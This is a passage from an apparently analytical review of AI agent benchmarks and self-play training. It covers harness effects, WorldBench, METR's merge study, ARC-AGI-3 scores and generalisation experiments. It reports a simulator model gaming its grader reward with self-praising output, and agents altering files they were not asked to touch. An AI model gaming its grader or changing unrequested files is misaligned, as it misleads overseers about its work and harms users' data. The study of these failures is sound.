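| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4 | Terminus-2, maximum | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | Terminus-2, high | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9 | DeepSeek's own, maximum | 50.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7 | Terminus-2, default | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 65.4 | Terminus-2, default | 54.0 |
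| GLM 5.1 | 63.5 | Terminus-2, default | 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 57.0 | Claude Code, default | 49.0 |

On TerminalWorld, every model used Terminus-2 at the model's default reasoning effort, which is medium for GPT-5.5. Without GPT-5.5, the correlation rises to 0.57. Even with all eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. Sampling error makes any relationship harder to detect, because a score on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points and most of the models are within ten points of each other.

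GPT-5.5's poor result probably isn't due to the change of harness. It scored 48.5% on TerminalWorld in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. Its scores in the two harnesses are almost equal, at 56.1% and 56.6%, if we exclude tasks on which the harness failed before the agent could start. The lower reasoning effort could still explain part of the fall.

The failed attempts are better evidence that the two benchmarks measure different things. The reference solutions in the full set use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which never appear in Terminal-Bench. In 55.3% of failed attempts, the agent never used a specialised tool that the reference solution relied on. One agent spent 56 turns trying to build a DjVu document by hand, although two programs for doing so were already installed. This weakness would hardly lower an agent's score on a benchmark that covers few tools.

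TerminalWorld also differs somewhat from ordinary work. Most of the recordings are prepared demonstrations, with little of the trial and error of a normal working day. The agents also had no internet access, and they might succeed more often if they could look up unfamiliar tools online.

### Which jobs do benchmarks cover?

All of these comparisons concern work done at a computer, mostly programming or data work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to the US government's classification of occupations. Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment.

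The benchmarks underrepresent some mostly digital jobs as well as manual ones. By their estimate, 88% of management work is digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. Benchmark tasks also tend to involve finding information or operating software, and seldom involve dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

Wang and colleagues suggest that designers favour fields where they can state a task clearly and check the result easily. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also needs clear tasks and checkable results, so training and testing may neglect the same kinds of work. If so, adding more benchmarks of the usual sort won't reveal how agents perform on the neglected work. The count is limited evidence of what developers care about, since a benchmark with few tasks can be more influential than one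 with thousands. GDPval has only 220 tasks but covers more occupational fields than nearly any other benchmark in the study. The lack of tests in law or management also doesn't mean that agents do that work badly.

### What the tests leave out

An agent can do what the user asked and still change files it should have left alone. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as updating spreadsheets, writing emails and arranging meetings. The files for each task include about 20 distractors, including outdated copies of the right document. An agent passes if the files it was supposed to change or create meet the requirements. A stricter score also requires it to leave every other existing file unchanged.

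For all nine models, the stricter score was 10.1 to 16.8 points lower than the pass rate. The last column gives the share of each model's passes in which it also changed something it shouldn't have.

| Model | Pass rate | Passed and left other files alone | Share of passes with unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 49.2 | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.3 | 34.6 | 31% |
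| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.9 | 24.1 | 41% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 21.5 | 10.8 | 50% |

The gap in points is nearly the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro and EuroLLM-9B, but a user could trust Gemini's passes much more. About one in six of them involved an unwanted change, compared with half of EuroLLM's.

The stricter score compares files byte by byte, so re-saving a spreadsheet without changing its contents could count as a failure, just as deleting a contract could. Ranaldi and colleagues also ran each task only once per model, and several of the models are old or small. But the omission they identify is common. A test suite for a bug fix runs the code but doesn't normally check whether the agent has, for example, overwritten the developer's notes.

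The maintainers of a software project decide which pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, to merge into the project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. After an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

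Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Adjusting the agents' acceptance rate for the human rate matters because maintainers also reject some good human work. If they accepted 80% of human-written patches and 40% of the agents' passing ones, the agents would be doing half as well as people, although the raw figure would suggest that 60% of their patches were inadequate. daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, reports an average merge rate 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

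The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the original problem. Better tests could catch the last two, but poor code quality is harder to test for.

These agents date from between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the figure of one half may be out of date. They also couldn't revise their patches after criticism, as a human contributor would, and METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what they can do. The three projects are long-established and may have stricter standards than many companies. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also describes SWE-bench tests that reject correct work, which lowers the models' scores. Still, this evidence suggests that an agent scoring 60% would finish far fewer than 60% of a team's bug fixes unaided.

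### One model, two scores

The choice of harness can affect a score more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. When its organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. A person would also find a long game harder with only brief notes to rely on after every move. The run with the Provider Adapter scored higher. It also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

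The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies the settings as retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations. With both enabled, Sol solved all six levels of one game, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

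Both of Astra's scores are valid measurements. The higher one, 99.9%, is more useful to a company deciding whether to use the model through OpenAI's own software. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different developers, although it may penalise a model that depends on features the harness lacks. Many reports mistakenly compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

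Less striking differences between harnesses are common. On TerminalWorld, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.5% in Terminus-2, 58.0% in Claude Code, 52.0% in mini-SWE-agent and 45.0% in OpenHands. Much of this spread came from installation problems. OpenHands failed to start on 43 of the 200 tasks, and excluding such failures, the four scores range from 57.3% to 64.8%. Chu and colleagues conclude that the harness affects cost more than ability. But if a harness won't install on an old server, the agent can't do the job there, however capable the model is.

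### When people work with the agents

Developers usually choose which tasks to give an agent, correct its mistakes and discard its failures. In a July 2026 field study of 802 developers by He et al., people working with AI opened 2.09 times as many pull requests, while the share that projects merged and the share they later reverted stayed flat. The number of merged pull requests must therefore also have roughly doubled.

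The field study's result can be reconciled with METR's finding that maintainers would reject half of the patches that passed the tests. METR's maintainers saw the agents' work without any human editing, whereas the developers in the field study could fix or drop a bad patch before anyone else saw it. Together, the results suggest that a person's judgement makes up for much of the difference between passing tests and being acceptable. They don't show how much time that takes, and a count of pull requests is weak evidence of how large or useful each change was.

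Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found a much bigger effect on coding than on finished software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%. One explanation is that the extra code is of little value. Another is that writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release and everything else, such as design, review and testing, takes the other 64%. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the time per release falls to

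0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. So the modest increase in releases is compatible with AI being very good at coding. It does mean that neither a coding benchmark nor a count of code changes is a good forecast of how much more software a company will ship.

### A lower level or a false trend?

A defender of benchmarks could accept all of these gaps but argue that they matter less than they seem. On this view, benchmark scores tend to move together because they reflect a general ability that also helps with real work, so a score can track progress even if it overstates how often an agent would succeed in an office.

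The comparisons give this argument considerable support. Making the requests more realistic lowered every coding model's score but hardly changed their ranking, and in WorldBench the stricter score only swapped the top two of nine models. On AgentGym2's messy tasks, larger Qwen3 models did better, scoring 4.1% at 8 billion parameters, 6.6% at 32 billion and 14.0% at 235 billion. Nex-N1-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for agent work, scored 15.7%, so that training improved more than performance on tidy benchmark tasks.

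We can separate the two issues with a simple ratio. Let b be an agent's benchmark score, w its success rate at real work, and c = w/b the share of the score that survives the move. Between an earlier agent and a later one,

w₂/w₁ = (b₂/b₁) × (c₂/c₁).

If c, the ratio of success at work to benchmark score, stays at 0.5 while the benchmark score doubles from 40% to 80%, success at work also doubles, from 20% to 40%. The benchmark score is twice the success rate at work, but it shows the proportional improvement correctly. If c instead falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over the same period, success at work rises only from 20% to 24%, so the benchmark also greatly overstates the improvement.

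Training on benchmark-shaped tasks could lower c over time by raising b faster than w. Agents that get better at exploiting the kind of grading flaws Shao and colleagues documented could also lower it. But c can also rise. In WorldBench, GPT-5's pass rate is 2.8 times EuroLLM's, while its rate of passing without unwanted changes is 4.5 times as high, so the simpler score understates the stronger model's advantage. In RealSWE, c was between 0.84 and 0.90 for every model and was not strongly related to ability. Both studies compare different models under the same conditions, so they provide only indirect evidence about change over time.

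Changing the harness can also distort a trend. The score appears to have risen almost thirteenfold, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9%, but it rose eightfold when both models used the standard harness. That is still a very large improvement on those puzzles.

METR's study is more direct evidence about the trend because its agents span more than a year of development. According to daily.dev, the maintainers' verdicts may have improved more slowly than the benchmark scores, but this finding is weaker than the one about the level. If it is right, c was falling during that period. Benchmark-shaped training may be one cause. Another may be that agents learned to write working code before they learned to write code that maintainers would accept.

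## Under what conditions does self-play training generalise?

An agent is useful on someone's own software only if its skills carry over to tasks and tools that weren't in its training. This generalisation can mean at least four things, and self-play experiments have tested some much more than others.

| Kind of generalisation | Example | Self-play systems that test it |
|---|---|---|
| To harder tasks of the same kind | From logic puzzles with three people to puzzles with eight | R-Zero, on competition problems |
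| To other subjects | From short programs to mathematics | Absolute Zero, and SPIRAL with games |
| To another harness or set of tools | The same shop database with differently named functions | Tool-R0, with new tools but the same format for calling them |
| To unfamiliar environments | From an online shop to a hospital's booking system | Self-play SWE-RL in part, with new repositories |

Explorer-Zero and Self-Challenging Agents don't test either of the last two, because they train and evaluate their agents in the same environments with the same functions.

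### What can a closed loop learn?

Suppose a model predicts that Python will round 2.5 to 3. Running the code returns 2, because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. Practice with an interpreter can correct this mistake, or any other about what follows from Python's rules, but it can't supply outside facts, such as who won last year's election or how a particular company names its database tables.

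Information theory makes this limit precise. Let W stand for the facts of the world, M for the model at the start, and D for the data that the loop generates. If D depends on W only through M, then

I(W; D) ≤ I(W; M),

where I(A; B) is how much B reveals about A. I.e. self-written data can't contain more about the world than the model already did. An interpreter adds information about Python, but none about elections.

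The inequality ignores how much computation it takes to extract information, so a model can still learn from self-play that adds no outside information. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaZero had a lot to learn. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product can be practically impossible, even though the product determines them completely. Absolute Zero's abduction tasks, which ask for an input that produces a given output, use the same asymmetry. They add no new information about the world, but they let the solver practise something it may not have been able to do before.

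*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* turns this idea into a definition of learnable information, which depends on the learner as well as the data. For data X, it looks for the predictor P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

among the predictors that a model with a given number of parameters and a given computing budget could implement. The first term is the length of the predictor's description in bits, and the second is the number of bits it leaves unexplained. For the best predictor, |P| is the learnable information, and the rest is noise as far as that model is concerned. Here is how 10,000 binary digits might divide up:

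| Data | Learnable bits | Unexplained bits |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Coin flips | Almost 0 | 10,000 |
| A complicated pattern with some noise | 200 | 1,000 |
| The same pattern, for a model too small to represent it | Almost 0 | 10,000 |

On this account, self-play keeps working only if the learnable information in its tasks keeps increasing. That leads to three proposed conditions:

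- Writing and checking tasks must be easier than solving them, and improvements in the solver must also reach the roles that write and check.
- The model's size, or its computing budget per task, must grow.
- The system must seek outside material that suits the solver's current ability.

There is little direct evidence for these conditions. It comes from estimates of learnable information, based on how far a model's prediction error fell as it trained on a set of tasks. Tasks from stronger proposers contained more learnable information, and induction tasks contained more than deduction or abduction tasks. But as solvers got larger, the estimate first rose and then fell, which fits poorly with the second condition. The theory guarantees only that a larger model can achieve a total description at least as short as a smaller model's, and the learnable part of that total can still shrink.

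Neither of the paper's two experiments used a system that met all three conditions, or checked whether tasks with more learnable information led to better scores on unfamiliar tests. The paper also acknowledges that some learnable structure may not help with the task at hand. The conditions are plausible hypotheses, and other systems provide better tests of them.

### Documents that the solver can't see

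*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer sees a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents, writes a question about it, and takes the reference answer from the passage. The solver sees only the question. The proposer can still misread the passage, but unlike in R-Zero, the reference answer does not depend on the solver's own answers.

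The table averages the scores in Yu and colleagues' comparison separately for five mathematics benchmarks and four general ones. General-Reasoner was trained on questions from the web without self-play, and R-Few is Yu and colleagues' own system.

| Training | Outside material | 4B, maths | 4B, general | 8B, maths | 8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53.1 | 27.9 | 63.3 | 33.1 |
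| Absolute Zero | Python | 59.8 | 30.8 | 66.4 | 35.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 61.1 | 32.2 | 67.6 | 36.3 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 64.6 | 35.0 | 68.8 | 38.8 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 questions | 63.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 36.9 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 questions | 63.8 | 34.3 | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 questions | 67.6 | 37.6 | 70.0 | 38.5 |

SPICE beats R-Zero in all four columns, by 1.2 to 3.5 points. The documents may not be the only reason, because the two systems differ in other ways. For example, SPICE trains partly on multiple-choice questions, which is also the format of MMLU-Pro and some of the other general tests. Liu and colleagues tested the documents' effect more directly by removing them from SPICE, and reported only limited improvement without them.

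SPICE also tested later versions of the solver on questions from the step-200 proposer. The solver's success rate rose from 55% to 85% by step 640. It therefore seems to have kept improving at this kind of question, at least over the length of the run, whereas R-Zero's solvers made no clear progress on a fixed set of their proposer's questions after the first iteration.

However, the multiple-choice format lets the proposer do fairly well by asking for obscure facts, because a solver that knows nothing about the subject still gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, SPICE's formula gives the proposer an average reward of 0.68 for such a question, compared with 0.91 for one that the solver has an even chance of answering. About 90% of these groups of eight guesses will include both right and wrong answers, so training can teach the solver the fact, which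 would be new knowledge from outside the model but not better reasoning.

A fixed collection may also run out of useful material, so *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* recommends a system that searches for new sources as it improves. SPICE's run was too short to show whether its collection would run out, because it used each document only about four times (128 documents per step for 640 steps).

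### A few thousand human questions

R-Few adds a small amount of human data to the R-Zero loop. The data is a pool of human questions containing 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, the 232,000-question set that General-Reasoner used in full. For each new question, the proposer's prompt includes zero to five random examples from this pool. The solver then trains on both the human questions and the proposer's questions, restricted to those with a solve rate between 30% and 70%.

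With the 5% pool, the 8B model beat R-Zero by 3.4 points in mathematics and 2.6 in other subjects, and slightly outscored General-Reasoner. More than half of each lead over R-Zero comes from one benchmark. AMC contributes 1.9 of the 3.4 points, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, contributes 1.5 of the 2.6. Both are small tests, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. At 4B, General-Reasoner was well ahead.

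The human examples did little on their own. When Yu and colleagues kept them but didn't train the proposer, the 8B model scored 68.0 in mathematics and 37.4 in other subjects, close to R-Zero's 67.6 and 36.3. Combining the examples with a trained proposer seems to matter, if these single runs are reliable.

Their baselines don't include a model trained on the same 11,600 questions without self-play, which is the comparison a developer would most want. Training on a set of that size can improve a model considerably by itself. In the SPIRAL experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems did slightly better than self-play.

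Yu and colleagues also drew the human examples from one subject at a time and tested the resulting models on the subjects in MMLU-Pro. Examples from a subject tended to help most in that subject. Mathematics examples helped most widely, and there were strong links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics. A developer could therefore choose examples to steer self-play towards a particular field, but the results also suggest that the gains don't spread evenly to fields the examples leave out.

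### More tasks or more environments?

Training an agent on a few tasks in each of many environments should do more to discourage habits that work only in some environments than training it on many tasks in one. Suppose an agent learns to assume that a customer always means their most recent order, and that this assumption works in 30% of environments. The habit has a 30% chance of working in one training environment chosen at random, but only a 0.2% chance of working in all of five chosen the same way.

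Self-play SWE-RL provides some indirect evidence on when self-play training generalises. Its agent performed no better when trained on the benchmarks' own repositories than on a larger set of other repositories. Either familiarity with a repository helps little, or the greater variety of the larger set made up for unfamiliarity. But both sets consist of code repositories with tests, so the result doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to a different type of work.

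In Self-Challenging Agents, a single model trained on all four environments did slightly worse than four separate models. Variety didn't help with the environments it was trained on, but it might have helped with a fifth, which the researchers didn't test. Some of what those agents learned would clearly not transfer to different tools. For instance, avoiding positional arguments would be useless or even harmful with a hotel-booking tool that requires them.

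*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments for language-model agents, finds that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly but have done much less work on measuring its diversity, complexity and fidelity. It lists the relationship between the range of environments and an agent's abilities as a topic for future research. Until someone measures that relationship, a claim that an agent trained in "thousands of environments" is hard to interpret, because the environments could all be variations on a single simulated shop.

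### Practising in a simulation

Real software is often slow, expensive or risky to practise on, so agents may practise in a simulation instead, and its fidelity matters. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a language model to simulate software. It reads the interaction so far and the agent's latest command, then writes what the computer would return, such as the contents of a file or an error message. The simulator is a separate model that learned from over 10 million records of interactions with real environments, so this isn't self-play. But the team trained agents in simulation and then tested them in real software, which few self-play experiments have tried.

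| Test | Before training | Basic simulation | Improved simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

The first two tests cover everyday digital work such as email and scheduling. For these, a general-purpose Qwen model provided the basic simulation, and the model trained as a simulator provided the improved one. A better simulator evidently made practice more useful.

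For the other two tests, the trained simulator provided both versions, but it received detailed instructions for each task only in the improved one. These described the hidden state, such as what a database contained, and told the simulator to introduce errors or hold back some results. The Qwen Team conclude that simulation needs this control to work at all in such environments. But the instructions made the simulation both more accurate and more difficult, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

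Training in the basic simulation lowered the score on Tool Decathlon, but the drop is too small to show clearly that practice in one environment harms performance in another. The percentages are consistent with a test of 108 tasks, which would mean the agent solved one fewer task after training in the basic simulation and four more after training in the improved one.

For the search experiment, the Qwen Team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 invented facts, such as a 2029 ranking of smartphones that don't exist. Because the agent couldn't answer from memory, it had to search. The simulator also kept complete answers out of the search results, so the agent had to open pages.

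They then tested the agent on WideSearch, which requires compiling tables of facts from the real web. Its score for individual table entries rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the first 60 steps. The simulation-trained agent went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to 4.0. The agent trained on live search went down to 1.5, since real search results often contain enough information already.

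In this experiment, a less realistic environment gave better training. Search was also the area where the simulator's predictions were least accurate, scoring 37.8 out of 100 on the team's own benchmark. Perhaps an agent needs to practise the process of searching, and the facts it finds while practising matter little. But the habit of opening more pages happens to suit WideSearch. On questions that a search result already answers, it would waste time, and SearchMaster's reward penalises it.

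The simulator learned to game its reward during training. Another language model graded each predicted response from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The simulator began adding remarks that praised its own output, such as a claim that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. It also repeated terms from the grader's instructions. An agent that practised with such a simulator could learn to expect success from commands that would fail on a real computer.

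To prevent this, the Qwen Team based a tenth of the reward on exact checks by a program, told the grader to require exact matches for predictable content, and hid the simulator's reasoning from the grader. The team describes these measures as effective, but most of the reward still comes from a grader that a model has already learned to exploit.

Learning to predict an environment might also make a model better at acting in one. In another experiment, the Qwen Team trained a model only to predict the environment's next response, with no tool calls, and tested it as an agent. Its scores rose on all seven benchmarks, including from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval, which covers a kind of environment absent from this training. That gain looks like transfer to an unfamiliar environment, which self-play papers rarely test.

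However, the experiment started from an early checkpoint. The released model of the same size scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval without any of this training. On QwenClawBench, the prediction-trained checkpoint scored 49.4 and the released model 47.9. So prediction training brought the checkpoint roughly level with a model given the company's usual training, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would add on top of that usual training.

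### Do self-written tasks generalise better than human ones?

Acikgoz and colleagues claim that agents generalise better when trained through self-play than when trained on fixed human datasets. They argue that a proposer can set tasks that target the solver's current weaknesses, whereas a fixed dataset reflects its designers' choices. As evidence, they report that Tool-R0 has a higher average score than agents trained on any of four curated datasets. The table breaks down these averages by benchmark.

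| Training data | ToolAlpaca | SealTool | NexusRaven | API-Bank | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM, 60,000 examples | 51.8 | 69.1 | 38.7 | 34.7 | 23.9 |
| Hammer, 210,000 | 45.6 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 33.1 | 19.4 |
| ToolACE, 12,000 | 45.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 53.7 | 14.1 |
| ToolRL, 4,000 | 46.5 | 72.8 | 34.1 | 62.0 | 14.9 |
| Tool-R0, self-written | 47.4 | 83.0 | 34.6 | 50.6 | 20.9 |

Tool-R0 comes first only on SealTool. On the other four benchmarks it averages 38.4, compared with 39.4 for ToolRL and 39.1 for ToolACE. If self-play produced generally better tool use, we would expect Tool-R0 to lead on more than one benchmark. It is more consistent than some of its rivals, even without curated examples, but consistent scores on five benchmarks don't show that it generalises beyond them.

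The tests also use the same kind of task as the training, with nearly the same grading. Acikgoz and colleagues measured how similar each training set was to the five benchmarks, and found that Tool-R0's self-written tasks were the most similar on average. They interpret this as broad coverage, but it is also a reason to doubt the claim about generalisation, because the model trained on the tasks most similar to the tests had to generalise the least to do well on them.

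People had some influence on that similarity because they chose how often the proposer should write about each subject, how many tools to put on the menu, and how many calls an answer should need. The proposer also received a higher reward if every value in the correct call appeared word for word in the request. This discourages requests like "book it for next Friday", where the agent has to work out the date.

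The systems in the table also differ in training method. Tool-R0 used reinforcement learning, while the models trained on curated data learned to imitate examples. Some of Tool-R0's advantage could come from this difference, and measuring how much would require training a model on the curated tasks with reinforcement learning.

The skills the model learned should transfer to other tools of the same type. Tool-R0 nearly halved errors such as choosing the wrong tool or inventing an argument, and almost eliminated badly formatted calls. The most common remaining errors were wrong or missing values, which depend more on understanding the request. These results don't test whether the agent can handle a different calling format.

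### A better test

A convincing experiment would train some copies of a model by self-play and others on human-written tasks, in the same environments and with the same total computing. The environments would include several types, such as shops, code repositories, office files and databases, and the researchers would leave each whole type out of training in turn. They would also have to avoid tailoring the proposer's instructions to the omitted type, because prompts can easily bring in knowledge of the tests, as Explorer-Zero's did.

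Each model would then take four tests, in familiar and unfamiliar environments, with the original harness and a changed one. The changed harness would rename the functions, reorder their arguments and alter the error messages, but leave the data and the correct outcomes as they were. The untrained model would take all four tests too, since a more awkward harness lowers everyone's scores. The results, as gains over the untrained model in percentage points, might look like this:

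| Test | Self-play | Human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar environments, original harness | 30 | 25 |
| Familiar environments, changed harness | 15 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar environments, original harness | 6 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar environments, changed harness | 3 | 8 |

In this invented example, self-play wins in the first row, which is the kind of result most self-play papers on agents report. But only a fifth of its gain carries over to unfamiliar environments with the original harness, compared with two fifths of the gain from training on human-written tasks. The reverse is just as possible, and existing experiments can't rule out either result.

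For estimating the average gain, the number of environments would matter more than the number of tasks in each. If the true gain varies between environments with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over five unfamiliar environments has a standard error of about 4.5 points, even with thousands of tasks in each. With forty environments and only 50 tasks in each, the standard error is about 2 points.
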